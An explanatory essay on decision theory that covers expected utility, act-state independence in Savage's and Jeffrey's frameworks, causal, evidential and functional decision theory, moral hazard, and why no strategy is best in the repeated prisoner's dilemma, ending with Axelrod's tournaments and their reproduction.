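# Perfect decision-making and what other agents punish: the dispute over independence assumptions in decision models

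## What it would mean to decide perfectly whatever others do

Decision theory is the study of how someone should choose when the outcome is uncertain. In its simplest examples, the world does not react to the chooser. Whether it rains, for instance, does not depend on whether a walker packs an umbrella. Other agents, however, can reward or punish what a person does, what they expect the person to do, or how the person decides. This raises the question of whether any way of deciding could still be the best one, whatever those agents choose to punish.

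Suppose an employer pays a bonus to staff who help a colleague in trouble without first considering what they would lose by helping. One employee weighs the pros and cons, correctly concludes that helping is worthwhile, and helps. The man at the next desk helps straight away. Only he gets the bonus, although both did the same thing. The first employee missed it because she deliberated at all, so deliberating more carefully would not have earned it for her.

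An employer who wants dependable staff has some reason to care how they decide. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) models why people place more trust in those who do good without considering the cost. In the model, people who do not look at the cost will cooperate when it matters, people who look cannot be relied on to do so, and evolution can favour not looking. But another employer, perhaps one running an audit office, could pay the bonus only to staff who do calculate.

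### Acts, states and expected utility

A decision problem consists of the acts open to the agent, the states the world might be in, and an outcome for each act in each state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The numbers in the example's table are utilities, which measure how strongly the walker prefers each outcome.

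| | It rains (probability 0.6) | It stays dry (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Leaving the umbrella comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so this walker should take it. In general,

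EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P_A(o) is its probability on the supposition that the agent does A. Much of the later disagreement concerns those words "on the supposition that". For the umbrella they are harmless, since packing one does not change the odds of rain; theorists call this assumption act-state independence.

A strategy, or policy, is a plan that fixes what the agent does after every possible observation, such as taking an umbrella if the forecast mentions rain and leaving it otherwise. A procedure is how the agent arrives at the choice. Two people can both take umbrellas but use different procedures, one calculating with probabilities and the other doing what her mother told her. A decision theory is more general than any of these. It is a rule that specifies which acts an agent may choose in any decision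 problem, given any beliefs and preferences.

### Four meanings of "perfect"

On the most demanding reading, a perfect way of deciding gets the best available outcome in every world. The umbrella already rules this out. Taking it is better if it rains and leaving it is better if it does not, so a walker who cannot foresee the weather has no act that wins both ways. (Sometimes one act does better than the others in every state. Decision theorists then say that it dominates them.)

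A more modest ideal asks only for the best expected outcome given the agent's beliefs. The essay *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, which concerns bargaining between advanced AI systems, calls a strategy ex ante optimal if it is the best one relative to the agent's uncertainty at the time of choosing. It calls a strategy ex post optimal if it in fact leaves the agent better off than the alternatives would have. Take a lottery ticket that costs $2 and has one chance in ten million of paying $5 million. On average it returns 50 cents, so someone who cares only about money should not buy it. If the ticket wins, buying it was optimal ex post but still a mistake ex ante. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, likewise argues that winning does not make it rational to have bought the ticket. Anyone who faults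 a way of deciding because a rival ended up richer therefore has to show that the rival was not just lucky.

A decision theory can also be called perfect if it is unbeaten across a stated set of problems, meaning that its followers do at least as well in each problem as followers of every rival theory. Whether a theory qualifies depends on the set. For problems like whether to carry an umbrella, with known odds, the rule "maximise expected utility" has no serious competitor when the measure is average results. It may have one when the set includes employers who pay people for thinking in a certain way.

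In the last meaning, a perfect decision is the one with the smallest worst-case loss, which may not be the one with the best expected outcome. The encyclopedia describes another walker, who minds the rain less and the umbrella more. Her utilities are 2 for getting wet, 4 for staying dry with the umbrella, and 8 for staying dry without it. Her expected utility is 4 if she takes the umbrella and 4.4 if she leaves it, so she should leave it. If she cares only about the worst that can happen, she should take it, because her worst outcome is 4 with the umbrella and 2 without it.

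Computer scientists have studied in detail the worst case against opponents that react. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012), a player chooses an action in each of T rounds and learns only the resulting loss, which the adversary may base on everything the player has done so far. Performance in such problems is usually measured by regret, which is how much less the player would have lost by playing some fixed action throughout. The usual definition assumes that the adversary would have reacted the same way if the player had acted differently. The paper instead uses policy regret, which accounts for how the adversary would have reacted to the alternative actions.

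They then prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every such adversary. Any algorithm has some action y that it plays first with probability p above zero. Suppose the adversary assigns no loss in the first round, then a loss of 1 in every later round if the first action was y, and 0 otherwise. Over T rounds, the player's expected loss is about pT, whatever it does after the first round, whereas a player who had stuck to any other action would have lost nothing. The player's standard regret is still exactly zero, because all actions have the same loss in any given round.

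In the worst case, no guarantee is possible because the adversary can punish a single move forever. A guarantee is possible if the adversary remembers only the last m rounds. The player can repeat each action for a block of rounds longer than m, so that for most of the block the adversary reacts only to that action. Using these blocks, an algorithm whose ordinary regret over T rounds grows like the square root of T has policy regret that grows no faster than T to the power 2/3, so the average policy regret per round shrinks towards zero.

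### What a world can respond to

Entanglement is any dependence, causal or not, between an agent's decision, or its way of deciding, and the state of the world it faces. Some kinds of entanglement leave the agent more room to adapt than others.

- The world can respond to the act. Studying raises a student's chance of passing an exam.
- It can respond to the strategy. An opponent who meets the same agent many times can work out the agent's plan and answer the plan as a whole.
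- It can respond to a prediction of the act. In Newcomb's problem, a much-discussed puzzle, a predictor has already put money in a box or left it empty according to a forecast of what the agent will choose.
- It can respond to the procedure, as the employer does. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, imagine a predictor who rewards exactly those agents who always pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet.
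- It can respond to the output of a decision theory. Someone can compute what the theory permits in a given problem and arrange the prizes accordingly, without knowing anything about the person who will choose.

An agent who dislikes how the world responds to her acts can act differently. That doesn't work for the calculating employee on the day, because she gets no bonus whether she helps or refuses.

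### Three decision theories

Under each of the three theories that matter most for the later cases, the agent should maximise expected utility. The theories differ in what the agent should suppose when weighing an act. V denotes the utility of the outcome and E the expectation.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats an act as evidence about the world. For each act a, the agent estimates how well she can expect things to go given that she does a, and she picks the act with the highest expected value, E(V | act = a). This estimate takes into account anything that correlates with the act, whether or not the act causes it.

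Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act only by what it causes, so it recommends the act with the highest E(V | do(act = a)). Here "do" means setting the act directly in a causal model, recomputing everything downstream of it and leaving the rest unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the contrast with EDT as one between efficacy and auspiciousness, since a good decision aims to produce a good outcome and not merely signs of one.

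In functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, the agent instead treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and intervenes on that output. She asks which output would be best, letting it vary wherever anyone computes the function or accurately predicts it. In symbols, she picks the a with the highest E(V | do(output of my decision function = a)). This requires a model of which facts depend logically on which others. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet knows how to derive such a model from observation, and they call this perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

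Two of their examples show the theories recommending different choices. In one, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Both get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect; a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the other twin nothing. An EDT agent cooperates, because her cooperating is excellent evidence that her twin does too. A CDT agent reasons that she cannot affect her twin's choice. If q is the probability that the twin cooperates, cooperating is worth q × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. So she defects, her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000. An FDT agent cooperates, because she takes one function to determine both choices.

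The other example separates FDT from EDT. An imaginary lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, which only 1% of people without the lesion get. Smoking itself is harmless and worth $1,000 to the agent, while avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. If smoking were certain evidence of the lesion and abstaining certain evidence against it, EDT would value smoking at $11,000 and abstaining at $990,000, so it would tell her to abstain. Some evidential theorists have refined the theory to avoid this result. CDT and FDT both tell her to smoke, since her choice doesn't cause the lesion and the lesion doesn't compute her choice. All three theories agree when an act is correlated only with its own effects.

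### Whether any ideal survives

The forum post *How can we compare decision theories?* describes a general way to make a decision theory lose. Two theories count as different only if there is some problem in which one recommends an act a and the other a different act b. Suppose a being who can simulate the agent then offers her a choice of two envelopes. One holds $1,000 in any case, and the other holds $1,000,000 if the simulated agent chose b in the earlier problem. Followers of the theory that recommends a can get at most $1,000. This method works against any theory that has a rival, so the post concludes that one theory can be better than another only for certain classes of problem.

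Yudkowsky and Soares accept this much, although they are arguing for their own theory. They write that for any theory, there can be problems that punish an agent for using it, or for behaving rationally in some other problem. They still hope for a theory that matches or beats every rival in all fair problems, roughly those in which the payoffs depend only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. They present this only as a possibility, conditional on someone finding a satisfactory formal definition of fairness.

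Another reply appeals to expected outcomes. A commenter on the post points out that the simulated agent knew nothing of the envelopes. She could only do what was best on her information, and her later loss was bad luck, as with a lottery ticket. If she had thought the envelopes likely, she should have allowed for them and perhaps chosen b. This seems right, but it makes the correct answer to one problem depend on the probability the agent assigns to every other problem that might reward or punish that answer. Another commenter finds this hard to accept.

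Expected results also change when opponents adapt. A third commenter imagines watching someone play a hundred rounds of rock-paper-scissors and counting 35 papers, 32 stones and 33 scissors. Against that record, always playing scissors has the best expected result, a net gain of three wins per hundred rounds, until the opponent notices and switches to stone. Choosing at random with equal odds gives up those three wins but breaks even on average against any opponent who cannot foresee the draws. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* makes a related point about bargaining. It argues that calling one method more effective than another is meaningless without specifying a distribution of opponents, and that capable agents with different histories may have met very different distributions.

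Nobody in these exchanges claims that any theory wins in every possible problem, or denies that some theories do better than others over some range of problems. The two sides disagree about whether there is a principled way to choose that range, other than excluding the problems in which a favoured theory loses. Skalse thinks the difficulty is serious because, in his own construction, rewards depend only on the act a person chooses, yet any given theory still does worse than some rival.

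Causal decision theorists have a further defence, which applies the ideal to dispositions instead of acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of Newcomb's problem, it can be rational to cultivate a disposition even though the act it later leads to is irrational. By the same reasoning, the calculating employee should have trained herself years ago to help without thinking, which is good advice if she could have known which employer she would work for.

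## Locking the car: when an act changes the odds

Many precautions change the chance of the event they guard against. Locking a car makes theft less likely, for example, whereas carrying an umbrella does not affect the chance of rain. The standard formal model of choice cannot directly represent an act's effect on such chances, because it gives each state of the world a single probability whichever act the agent chooses.

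### Savage's model

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book first published in 1954, defined a state as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and an act as a function that attaches a consequence to each state. In his example, a man has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, possibly rotten, still in its shell. Breaking the sixth into the bowl is the function that yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first leaves him a saucer to wash in both states but protects the other five. The expected utility of an act A is then

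EU(A) = Σ P(s) × U(A, s),

where the sum runs over the states s, and U(A, s) is the utility of doing A in state s. The act appears in the utilities but not in the probabilities.

Savage wanted to work out what people believe from what they choose, and this separation helped him do so. To learn which of two eggs someone thinks is more likely to be good, he suggested offering her a dollar if the egg she names is good. Her answer reveals her belief because betting on an egg doesn't change whether it is good.

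### How dominance misleads the driver

Suppose the driver loses 10 in trouble by locking the car and 500 if there is a theft. The probability of theft is 0.1 if she locks the car and 0.5 if she doesn't. Her losses are as follows.

| | Theft | No theft |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | 510 | 10 |
| Leave unlocked | 500 | 0 |

Locking the car lowers the probability of theft from 0.5 to 0.1, so the correct expected losses are 10 + 0.1 × 500 = 60 if she locks it and 0.5 × 500 = 250 if she does not. The dominance argument leaves out this change in probability because it compares the acts only within each column, where leaving the car unlocked is always better by 10. Savage's formula also favors leaving it unlocked, because it uses the same probability of theft p for both acts. The expected loss is then 10 + 500p if she locks the car and 500p if she does not, so not locking is better for every value of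 p.

In the textbook chapter *Decision Theory*, Titelbaum repeats a student's version of the fallacy. The student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study.

The same fault affects one of Savage's basic principles. A businessman would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the next presidential election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win. Savage concluded that he should buy without waiting for the result, and called this the sure-thing principle. In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Pearl (2016) recounts how the philosopher Richard Jeffrey later changed the story so that the election is for mayor and buying the property improves the Democrat's chances. Pearl adds that the businessman expects a Democratic mayor to ruin the city whether he buys or not. Buying could then be a good deal after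 the election, whoever has won, but a terrible one before it.

Titelbaum writes that Savage recognised the limitation and required acts and states to be independent. According to Pearl, nobody knows whether Savage noticed the flaw, since Savage's own example tacitly assumes that a property deal cannot change the result of a presidential election. Either way, the principle is safe only if acts and states are independent.

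### Letting the probabilities depend on the act

Jeffrey's own repair, published in 1965, was to replace the probability of each state with its probability given the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(s | A) × U(A, s).

This formula gives the correct losses for the car, 60 and 250. It is the evidential formula from the previous section, written out state by state. When the act does not change the probability of any state, P(s | A) equals P(s), so the formula reduces to Savage's and dominance reasoning is safe again.

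Titelbaum works through Jeffrey's example of a nation deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons, knowing that its rival will do the same. The utilities are −100 for war and 0 for peace if it arms, and −50 for war and 50 for peace if it disarms. Disarming is better by 50 whether there is war or peace. However, a believer in deterrence might put the probability of war at 0.1 if the nation arms and 0.8 if it disarms. Arming then has an expected utility of −10 and disarming −30. Someone who thinks weapons have no effect on the likelihood of war would use the same probability for both acts and favour disarming by 50. The two sides can express their disagreement in the formula as different probabilities, but the formula does not settle whether deterrence works.

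An advantage of this approach, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, is that people can describe a decision as they see it, without first finding states that their acts don't affect. The drawback is that choices reveal less about beliefs. Two probability functions can fit the same preferences in Jeffrey's theory even if they disagree about which of two events is more likely. Many economists, who prefer to infer beliefs from behaviour, have largely ignored the theory, perhaps for this reason.

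### Redescribing the states

The other repair keeps Savage's formula and changes the states. Each state now describes how theft depends on what the driver does, rather than whether a theft will happen. Philosophers, following David Lewis, call such a state a dependency hypothesis. With two acts and two possible results, there are four dependency hypotheses. The table gives one set of probabilities that fits the example.

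| State | Probability | Loss if she locks | Loss if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft either way | 0.1 | 510 | 500 |
| Theft only if unlocked | 0.4 | 10 | 500 |
| Theft only if locked | 0 | 510 | 0 |
| No theft either way | 0.5 | 10 | 0 |

Locking the car affects only how much she loses under whichever of these descriptions is true, not which one is true. Savage's formula therefore applies, and the expected losses are again 60 and 250. Leaving the car unlocked no longer dominates, because in the second state locking it saves the car.

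The third state is possible, since a thief might take a lock as a sign that there is something worth stealing. The original odds do not fix its probability, which can be any value x from 0 to 0.1. The other three probabilities are then 0.1 − x, 0.4 + x and 0.5 − x, in the order of the table. The expected losses are the same for every x, so the driver can choose well without knowing exactly how likely each state is.

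Savage had used this device himself. For a cook who doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet, he distinguished four states, combining the egg's condition (good or rotten) with the answer to that question (yes or no). He thought it obvious that this solution works in general, though he allowed that a thorough analysis might not be trivial. The encyclopedia treats smoking similarly. A smoker deciding whether to quit cannot use her lifespan as the state, because quitting would change it, but she can use how her body tends to react to smoke.

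A closely related proposal keeps the two original states but changes their weights. In Allan Gibbard and William Harper's version, which Dorst describes in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, the weight of a state is the probability that it would come about if the agent performed the act. For an unlocked car, the weight of theft is the combined probability of the first two rows of the table, 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.

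The encyclopedia objects that redescription undermines Savage's larger project. To infer the driver's beliefs from her choices, a modeller must first know which states she regards as independent of her acts, and so must already know some of her beliefs. This is a serious problem for an economist observing her choices, but it matters much less to the driver, who can consult her own beliefs while deciding.

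Savage's framework also counts every function from states to consequences as an act the agent must be able to rank. The forum post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objects that this includes acts the agent judges impossible, such as flipping a coin to control whether a nuclear attack happens. Redescribing the states makes such acts easy to find. For example, the driver would have to rank an act that leaves the car safe in the state "theft either way", even though that state's description rules this out.

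The number of states also grows quickly. With five possible precautions and two results, there are 2⁵ = 32 dependency hypotheses. If a thief watches the driver for a week and responds to her whole pattern of locking, there are 2⁷ = 128 patterns and 2¹²⁸ hypotheses about which ones end in theft. Savage recommended treating a whole plan as one act, but admitted that nobody could plan even a picnic by considering every possible plan and state. People have to work with small, simplified worlds, and he knew of no complete rules for choosing them.

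### Moral hazard

Economists know the driver's problem from the insurer's side. Suppose an insurer covers the full 500 and charges a premium of 50, assuming its customers lock their cars. A fully insured driver gains nothing from locking and saves 10 by leaving the car unlocked, so the expected payout rises from 50 to 250. The insurer has made the same mistake as in the first table by assuming that the probability of theft is the same whatever contract it sells.

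Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers often reduce it with a deductible, which makes the customer bear the first part of any loss. With a deductible of d, the driver expects to lose 10 + 0.1d if she locks the car and 0.5d if she does not, so she will lock it whenever d is above 25. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) gives the example of fire insurance so generous that some customers burn down their own houses.

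Baccelli is mainly concerned with how influence over the odds affects Savage's method of inferring beliefs from bets. He imagines a manager who can influence whether a colleague promotes someone, moving the probability anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4. Suppose she values bets at their average winnings. A bet that pays $100 if the promotion happens is worth $75 to her, because she will recommend the promotion. A bet that pays $100 if it doesn't happen is also worth $75, because she will then advise against it. An observer who doesn't know about her influence would conclude that her probabilities for the two outcomes add up to 1.5.

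The economist Jacques Drèze built a theory for such people. The agent has a set Π of probability distributions, one for each way she can steer events, and values a bet f by the best of them:

V(f) = max over π in Π of E_π[U(f)].

To justify this formula, Drèze (1987), in *Moral expectation with moral hazard*, weakened an axiom about timing. If a coin toss decides which of the two $100 bets the manager holds, the usual axiom requires her not to care whether the toss comes before or after the promotion decision. But if it comes before, she can steer towards the outcome that wins her bet and expect $75, rather than the $50 she can expect if it comes after. Drèze required only that she never strictly prefer the later toss. With the other usual axioms, this implies that she maximises expected utility over a set of probabilities.

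Such an agent can break the sure-thing principle, because changing the prizes may change which states she wants to make more likely. Baccelli shows that Savage's framework can still describe her bets as functions from states to prizes if it uses a set of probabilities instead of a single one. This counts against the claim that the framework makes sense only when acts and states are independent, at least when the aim is to describe betting behaviour.

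Replacing the maximum in Drèze's formula with a minimum gives Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's well-known rule for cautious choice. Baccelli notes that such caution can be interpreted as playing against an opponent who can shift the probabilities to the agent's disadvantage. If the opponent had the manager's influence over the promotion, each of the $100 bets would be worth only $25. The single-probability model leaves out both helpful and hostile responses.

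Drèze's theory does not exactly fit the driver's case, because it assumes that influencing events costs nothing, and locking the car costs her 10. A theory by another economist, Edi Karni, allows for such costs but assumes that an observer can see what a person does to influence events. But an insurer usually cannot check whether each customer locked the car.

### What redescription leaves open

For the driver, the two repairs agree because the lock does prevent thefts. They can disagree when an act is only a sign of something else. Suppose the figures of 0.1 and 0.5 come from police records, but the lock is useless. Careful owners lock their cars and also park in quiet streets, where there are few thieves. Then the only dependency hypotheses with any probability are "theft either way" and "no theft either way". Locking wastes 10, and the dominance argument is correct. Jeffrey's formula,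 applied to the raw figures, still gives 60 for locking and 250 for not locking.

Pearl concludes that Jeffrey's independence condition is too strong. Pearl's corrected version of the sure-thing principle requires an event B to be equally probable whether one does f or g, that is, P(B | do(f)) = P(B | do(g)). This rules out cases in which the acts affect B, but allows a merely statistical connection between them. A defender of Jeffrey can reply that the driver knows which street she has parked in, and that once she accounts for that, she learns nothing more about the risk of theft from locking the car. This reply works here, but it depends on her knowing what produces the correlation.

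The case is harder when someone forecasts the driver's act. Suppose a gang decides at noon whether to send a tow truck for her car that evening. The truck can take the car whether or not it is locked, but the gang sends it only for drivers it expects to leave their cars unlocked, because it thinks they are slow to report a theft. Its forecasts are right 90% of the time, whether or not the driver locks her car. She can describe the states in two ways.

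If the states are "truck sent" and "no truck", nothing she does in the evening affects which one is true. Leaving the car unlocked is better by 10 in both. Skyrms (1990) holds that Savage's theory gives the right answers in cases like this, provided that the acts have no causal influence on the states.

If the states are "forecast right" and "forecast wrong", their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 whatever she does. Locking the car costs 10 when the forecast is right and 510 when it is wrong, for an expected loss of 60. Leaving it unlocked costs 500 when the forecast is right and nothing when it is wrong, for an expected loss of 450. By this calculation, she should lock the car.

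Each description satisfies a different independence requirement. In the first, the states are causally independent of the act but correlated with it. In the second, each state has the same probability given either act, but once the gang has made its forecast, the driver's choice determines whether the forecast was right. Savage's formula can be applied to either table, so she cannot use it to choose between them.

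## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: opponents that call for opposite first moves

People who deal with each other repeatedly can reward and punish without forecasting, because each can respond to what the other has already done. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time in every round whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows the points one player gets.

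| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

The payoffs follow the same pattern as in the case of the twins in separate rooms. Defecting is better in a single round whatever the other player does, yet two players who defect get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would each get by cooperating. When the players will meet again, the single-round argument for defecting has the same fault as the argument for leaving the car unlocked, because it leaves out how a move may affect what the other player does later.

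*The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) gives each round a weight w, between 0 and 1, relative to the round before. Later rounds count for less because the players may never meet again and because they care more about the present. If w is 0.9, a point in every round is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points a round, so unbroken cooperation is worth 30. The players don't know which round will be the last. If they did, they could defect in it without being punished later. They would then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before that, and so on back to the first.

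Savage's approach of treating a whole plan as one act works well here. The agent's act is her strategy for the entire game, and the state of the world is the other player's strategy. His strategy specifies how he would respond to anything she might do, so it is a dependency hypothesis, and her choice does not alter it. The remaining question is whether one strategy is best in every state.

### Why no strategy is best against everyone

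Axelrod's first proposition is that if the discount parameter w is high enough, no strategy is best regardless of the strategy the other player uses. The proof needs only two opponents, one that always defects and one, called Grim, that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever.

Against the player who always defects, cooperating in any round scores 0 instead of 1 and gains nothing later. The best reply is to defect throughout, which is worth 10. Someone who cooperates in the first round and defects from then on gets 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

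Against Grim, steady cooperation is worth 30. Defecting at the start earns 5 points, but from the second round on the best she can get is 1 point a round, for a total of 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. Defecting later is also worse than continuing to cooperate. After twenty rounds of cooperation, defecting is still worth 14 from that point on and cooperating 30, though both values are discounted because they come later.

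Every strategy must choose its first move before the other player has revealed anything. If it cooperates, it scores less than it could have against the constant defector, and if it defects, it scores less than it could have against Grim. Randomizing does not avoid this loss, because a player who cooperates first with probability p gives up, on average, at least p points against the constant defector and at least 16(1 − p) points against Grim.

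For other values of w, cooperating with Grim is better than defecting from the start when

3/(1 − w) > 5 + w/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 3 > 5 − 4w, so w must be above 1/2 against Grim. The threshold is lower against a more generous opponent who defects in the first round, then cooperates for ever if she opened with cooperation and defects for ever if she did not. Cooperating first loses her 1 point in that round, but she can then defect against his cooperation and gain 4 points in every later round. This is worthwhile when 4w/(1 − w) is above 1, that is, when w is above 1/5. Below 1/5, no future reward can make up for the points lost by cooperating now, so defecting throughout is best against any opponent.

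### Why learning does not remove the problem

The agent can begin cautiously to try to work out whom she is facing. This works with the constant defector, who reveals himself in the first round, but it fails when her opponent could also be a third type, who cooperates whatever she does.

| Other player | She always defects | She cooperates first, then copies his last move | She always cooperates |
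|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Grim | 14 | 30 | 30 |
| Always cooperates | 50 | 30 | 30 |

As long as she cooperates, Grim and the unconditional cooperator behave identically, however many rounds they play. She can find out which one she has met only by defecting, and if he turns out to be Grim, he will never cooperate again.

Suppose she knows that she faces one of these two, and r is the probability that he always cooperates. Defecting from the start is worth 50r + 14(1 − r) on average, which is more than 30 if r is above 4/9. In that case she should defect at once, and otherwise she should never defect. She has no reason to wait, because cooperating gives her no evidence about which one he is.

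As in Arora, Dekel and Tewari's proof, the difficulty comes from the length of the punishment. If the other player merely copies her previous move, she can defect once and then go back to cooperating. She then earns 5, then 0, then 3 in each later round, for a total of 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3, so she loses only 0.7 points by experimenting instead of 16.

### How much each mistake costs

The proposition does not make all strategies equally good. At w = 0.9, a player loses 16 points by defecting first against Grim, but can lose as little as 1 by cooperating first against the constant defector. If those are the only possible opponents, she should cooperate first if she thinks the chance of facing Grim is above 1/17, or about 6%. Axelrod gets the same fraction for a population of constant defectors joined by newcomers who cooperate first and then copy the other player's previous move. If everyone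 meets at random, the newcomers do better than the natives once they make up more than 1/17 of the population.

That calculation depends on the list of opponents, which can be chosen to favour any sequence of moves, because every sequence is the best one against some opponent. For example, a player might defect in every round whose number is prime and cooperate in the rest. That sequence is best against an opponent who cooperates as long as the player keeps to it and defects for ever once the player departs from it. Keeping to it earns at least 3 points a round. Departing from it earns at most 14 points from then on, while continuing would have earned at least 30.

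The forum post *How can we compare decision theories?* starts from the proof with Grim and the constant defector, and asks whether a similar proof could show that no decision theory is best. The parallel is imperfect because a decision theory, unlike a single strategy, can advise the agent to defect if she expects a constant defector and to cooperate if she expects Grim. If her beliefs are accurate, she loses nothing in either game. The proof does show that there is no best strategy even if we consider only fair problems, since the payoffs here depend only on the moves. It leaves open whether a best decision theory exists, though a sceptic could fairly ask how the agent would form accurate beliefs about a stranger before the first move.

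Preparing for the worst case gives a definite answer, which is to defect in every round. This guarantees at least 10 points, and no strategy can guarantee more, because no one can score more than 10 against an opponent who always defects. Axelrod warns against this reasoning. A chess player can safely assume that her opponent will make the move she fears most, since one side's gain is the other's loss. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same assumption leads her to defect, which provokes the punishment she feared.

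Another kind of strategy guarantees only that a player's long-run average score never falls below the opponent's. Wang and Lin (2019) study these strategies in *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Constant defection is one. Copying the opponent's last move is another, because the opponent can exploit the copier at most one more time than the copier exploits the opponent, and one round makes no difference to a long-run average. But a player with this guarantee can still score poorly, as when two constant defectors tie with 10 points each.

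### What punishment can hold in place

Requiring both players to choose sensibly excludes very little, so we can't assume it would eliminate Grim and similar strategies, however contrived they may look. Game theorists usually express this requirement as a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player would gain by switching alone. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) summarises the relevant result, known as the folk theorem. If the game is likely enough to continue, an equilibrium can produce any achievable pair of payoffs in which both players get at least what they would get from mutual defection.

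Some of these equilibria are plainly unfair. Suppose one player cooperates in every round, while the other cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones. If either breaks the pattern, both defect forever. With w at 0.9, the pattern is worth about 15.8 to the first player and 39.5 to the second. The first player still can't gain by deviating. If she defects in an odd round, she gets 14 instead of 15.8. If she defects in an even round, she gets 10 from then on, whereas continuing the pattern is worth 0.9 × 15.8, or about 14.2. Defecting would be a mistake for her, but only because the other player is ready to punish her for refusing a bad deal.

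Boyd and Richerson (1992) reach a similar conclusion for larger groups in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. Punishment can stabilise cooperation, but it can also stabilise almost any other behaviour. Henrich and Boyd (2001), however, point out that punishing offenders lowers the punisher's own payoff but benefits everyone, so members who cooperate but leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish.

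One way to close this gap is to punish people who fail to punish. In a hypothetical village, everyone wears a heavy hat that benefits nobody, and each wearer loses 2 points a day in discomfort. The villagers fine anyone without a hat 5 points. Each villager loses 1 point by taking part in a fine, and the others fine anyone who refuses 5 points too. If everyone else follows these rules, no villager gains by breaking either one, because they would lose more from the fine than from wearing the hat or helping to punish. The same fines would enforce a ban on hats just as well.

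The arithmetic explains how such a custom lasts, but not how it begins. *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* (2022) models the origins of such customs and implies that harmful norms are just as likely to evolve as beneficial ones. In that model, whether a norm evolves depends on how much it disadvantages the individual, regardless of whether the group benefits.

Evolution does not favour a single winning strategy in the repeated game either. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, it outperforms any rare newcomer. *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Boyd and Lorberbaum, 1987) showed that no strategy without random moves meets this standard. García and van Veelen describe how cooperation can break down in a population where everyone cooperates first and then copies the opponent's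 last move. Unconditional cooperators do equally well there, so their numbers can drift upwards. Once there are enough of them, constant defectors can invade by exploiting them. According to García and van Veelen, every equilibrium can be upset by some such sequence of newcomers, and their simulations accordingly move back and forth between cooperation and defection.

### Tournaments between programs

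A proof about all possible opponents does not establish what works against the opponents people actually devise. To find out, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a tournament. Each of the 14 entries played games of 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The simplest entry won. It was Anatol Rapoport's tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It averaged 504 points a game, compared with the 600 that constant mutual cooperation would have earned. The top eight programs never defected first before the last few rounds. Each of them averaged at least 472 points, and the best of the others averaged 401.

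Axelrod then identified three programs that would have beaten tit for tat in this field. One of them, tit for two tats, retaliates only after two defections in a row, and would have averaged 532 points. He circulated these findings and held a second tournament, which drew 62 entries. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered tit for two tats, but it came 24th because other entrants had also read the findings. It lost points partly to a program called Tester, which defects in the first round and, if the other player doesn't retaliate, soon begins to defect in every other round. Since Tester never defects twice in a row, tit for two tats never retaliates. Tester itself finished 46th, and tit for tat won again.

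A program could also undermine its own success by driving out the programs it exploited. Axelrod simulated a series of further tournaments, or generations, in which the number of copies of each program grew or shrank according to its score. Harrington, the only program in the top fifteen that would defect first, became more common for about two hundred generations. By then the programs it exploited were dying out, and by the thousandth generation Harrington had died out too.

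The code that ran Axelrod's second tournament has not survived, but Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the 63 original programs, including the random one, working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry, a more elaborate relative of tit for tat that could escape cycles of retaliation, won about 31%. Tit for tat, which won Axelrod's original run, was therefore the most likely winner, but with different random draws Borufsen's entry might have won and become the most famous strategy in the subject.

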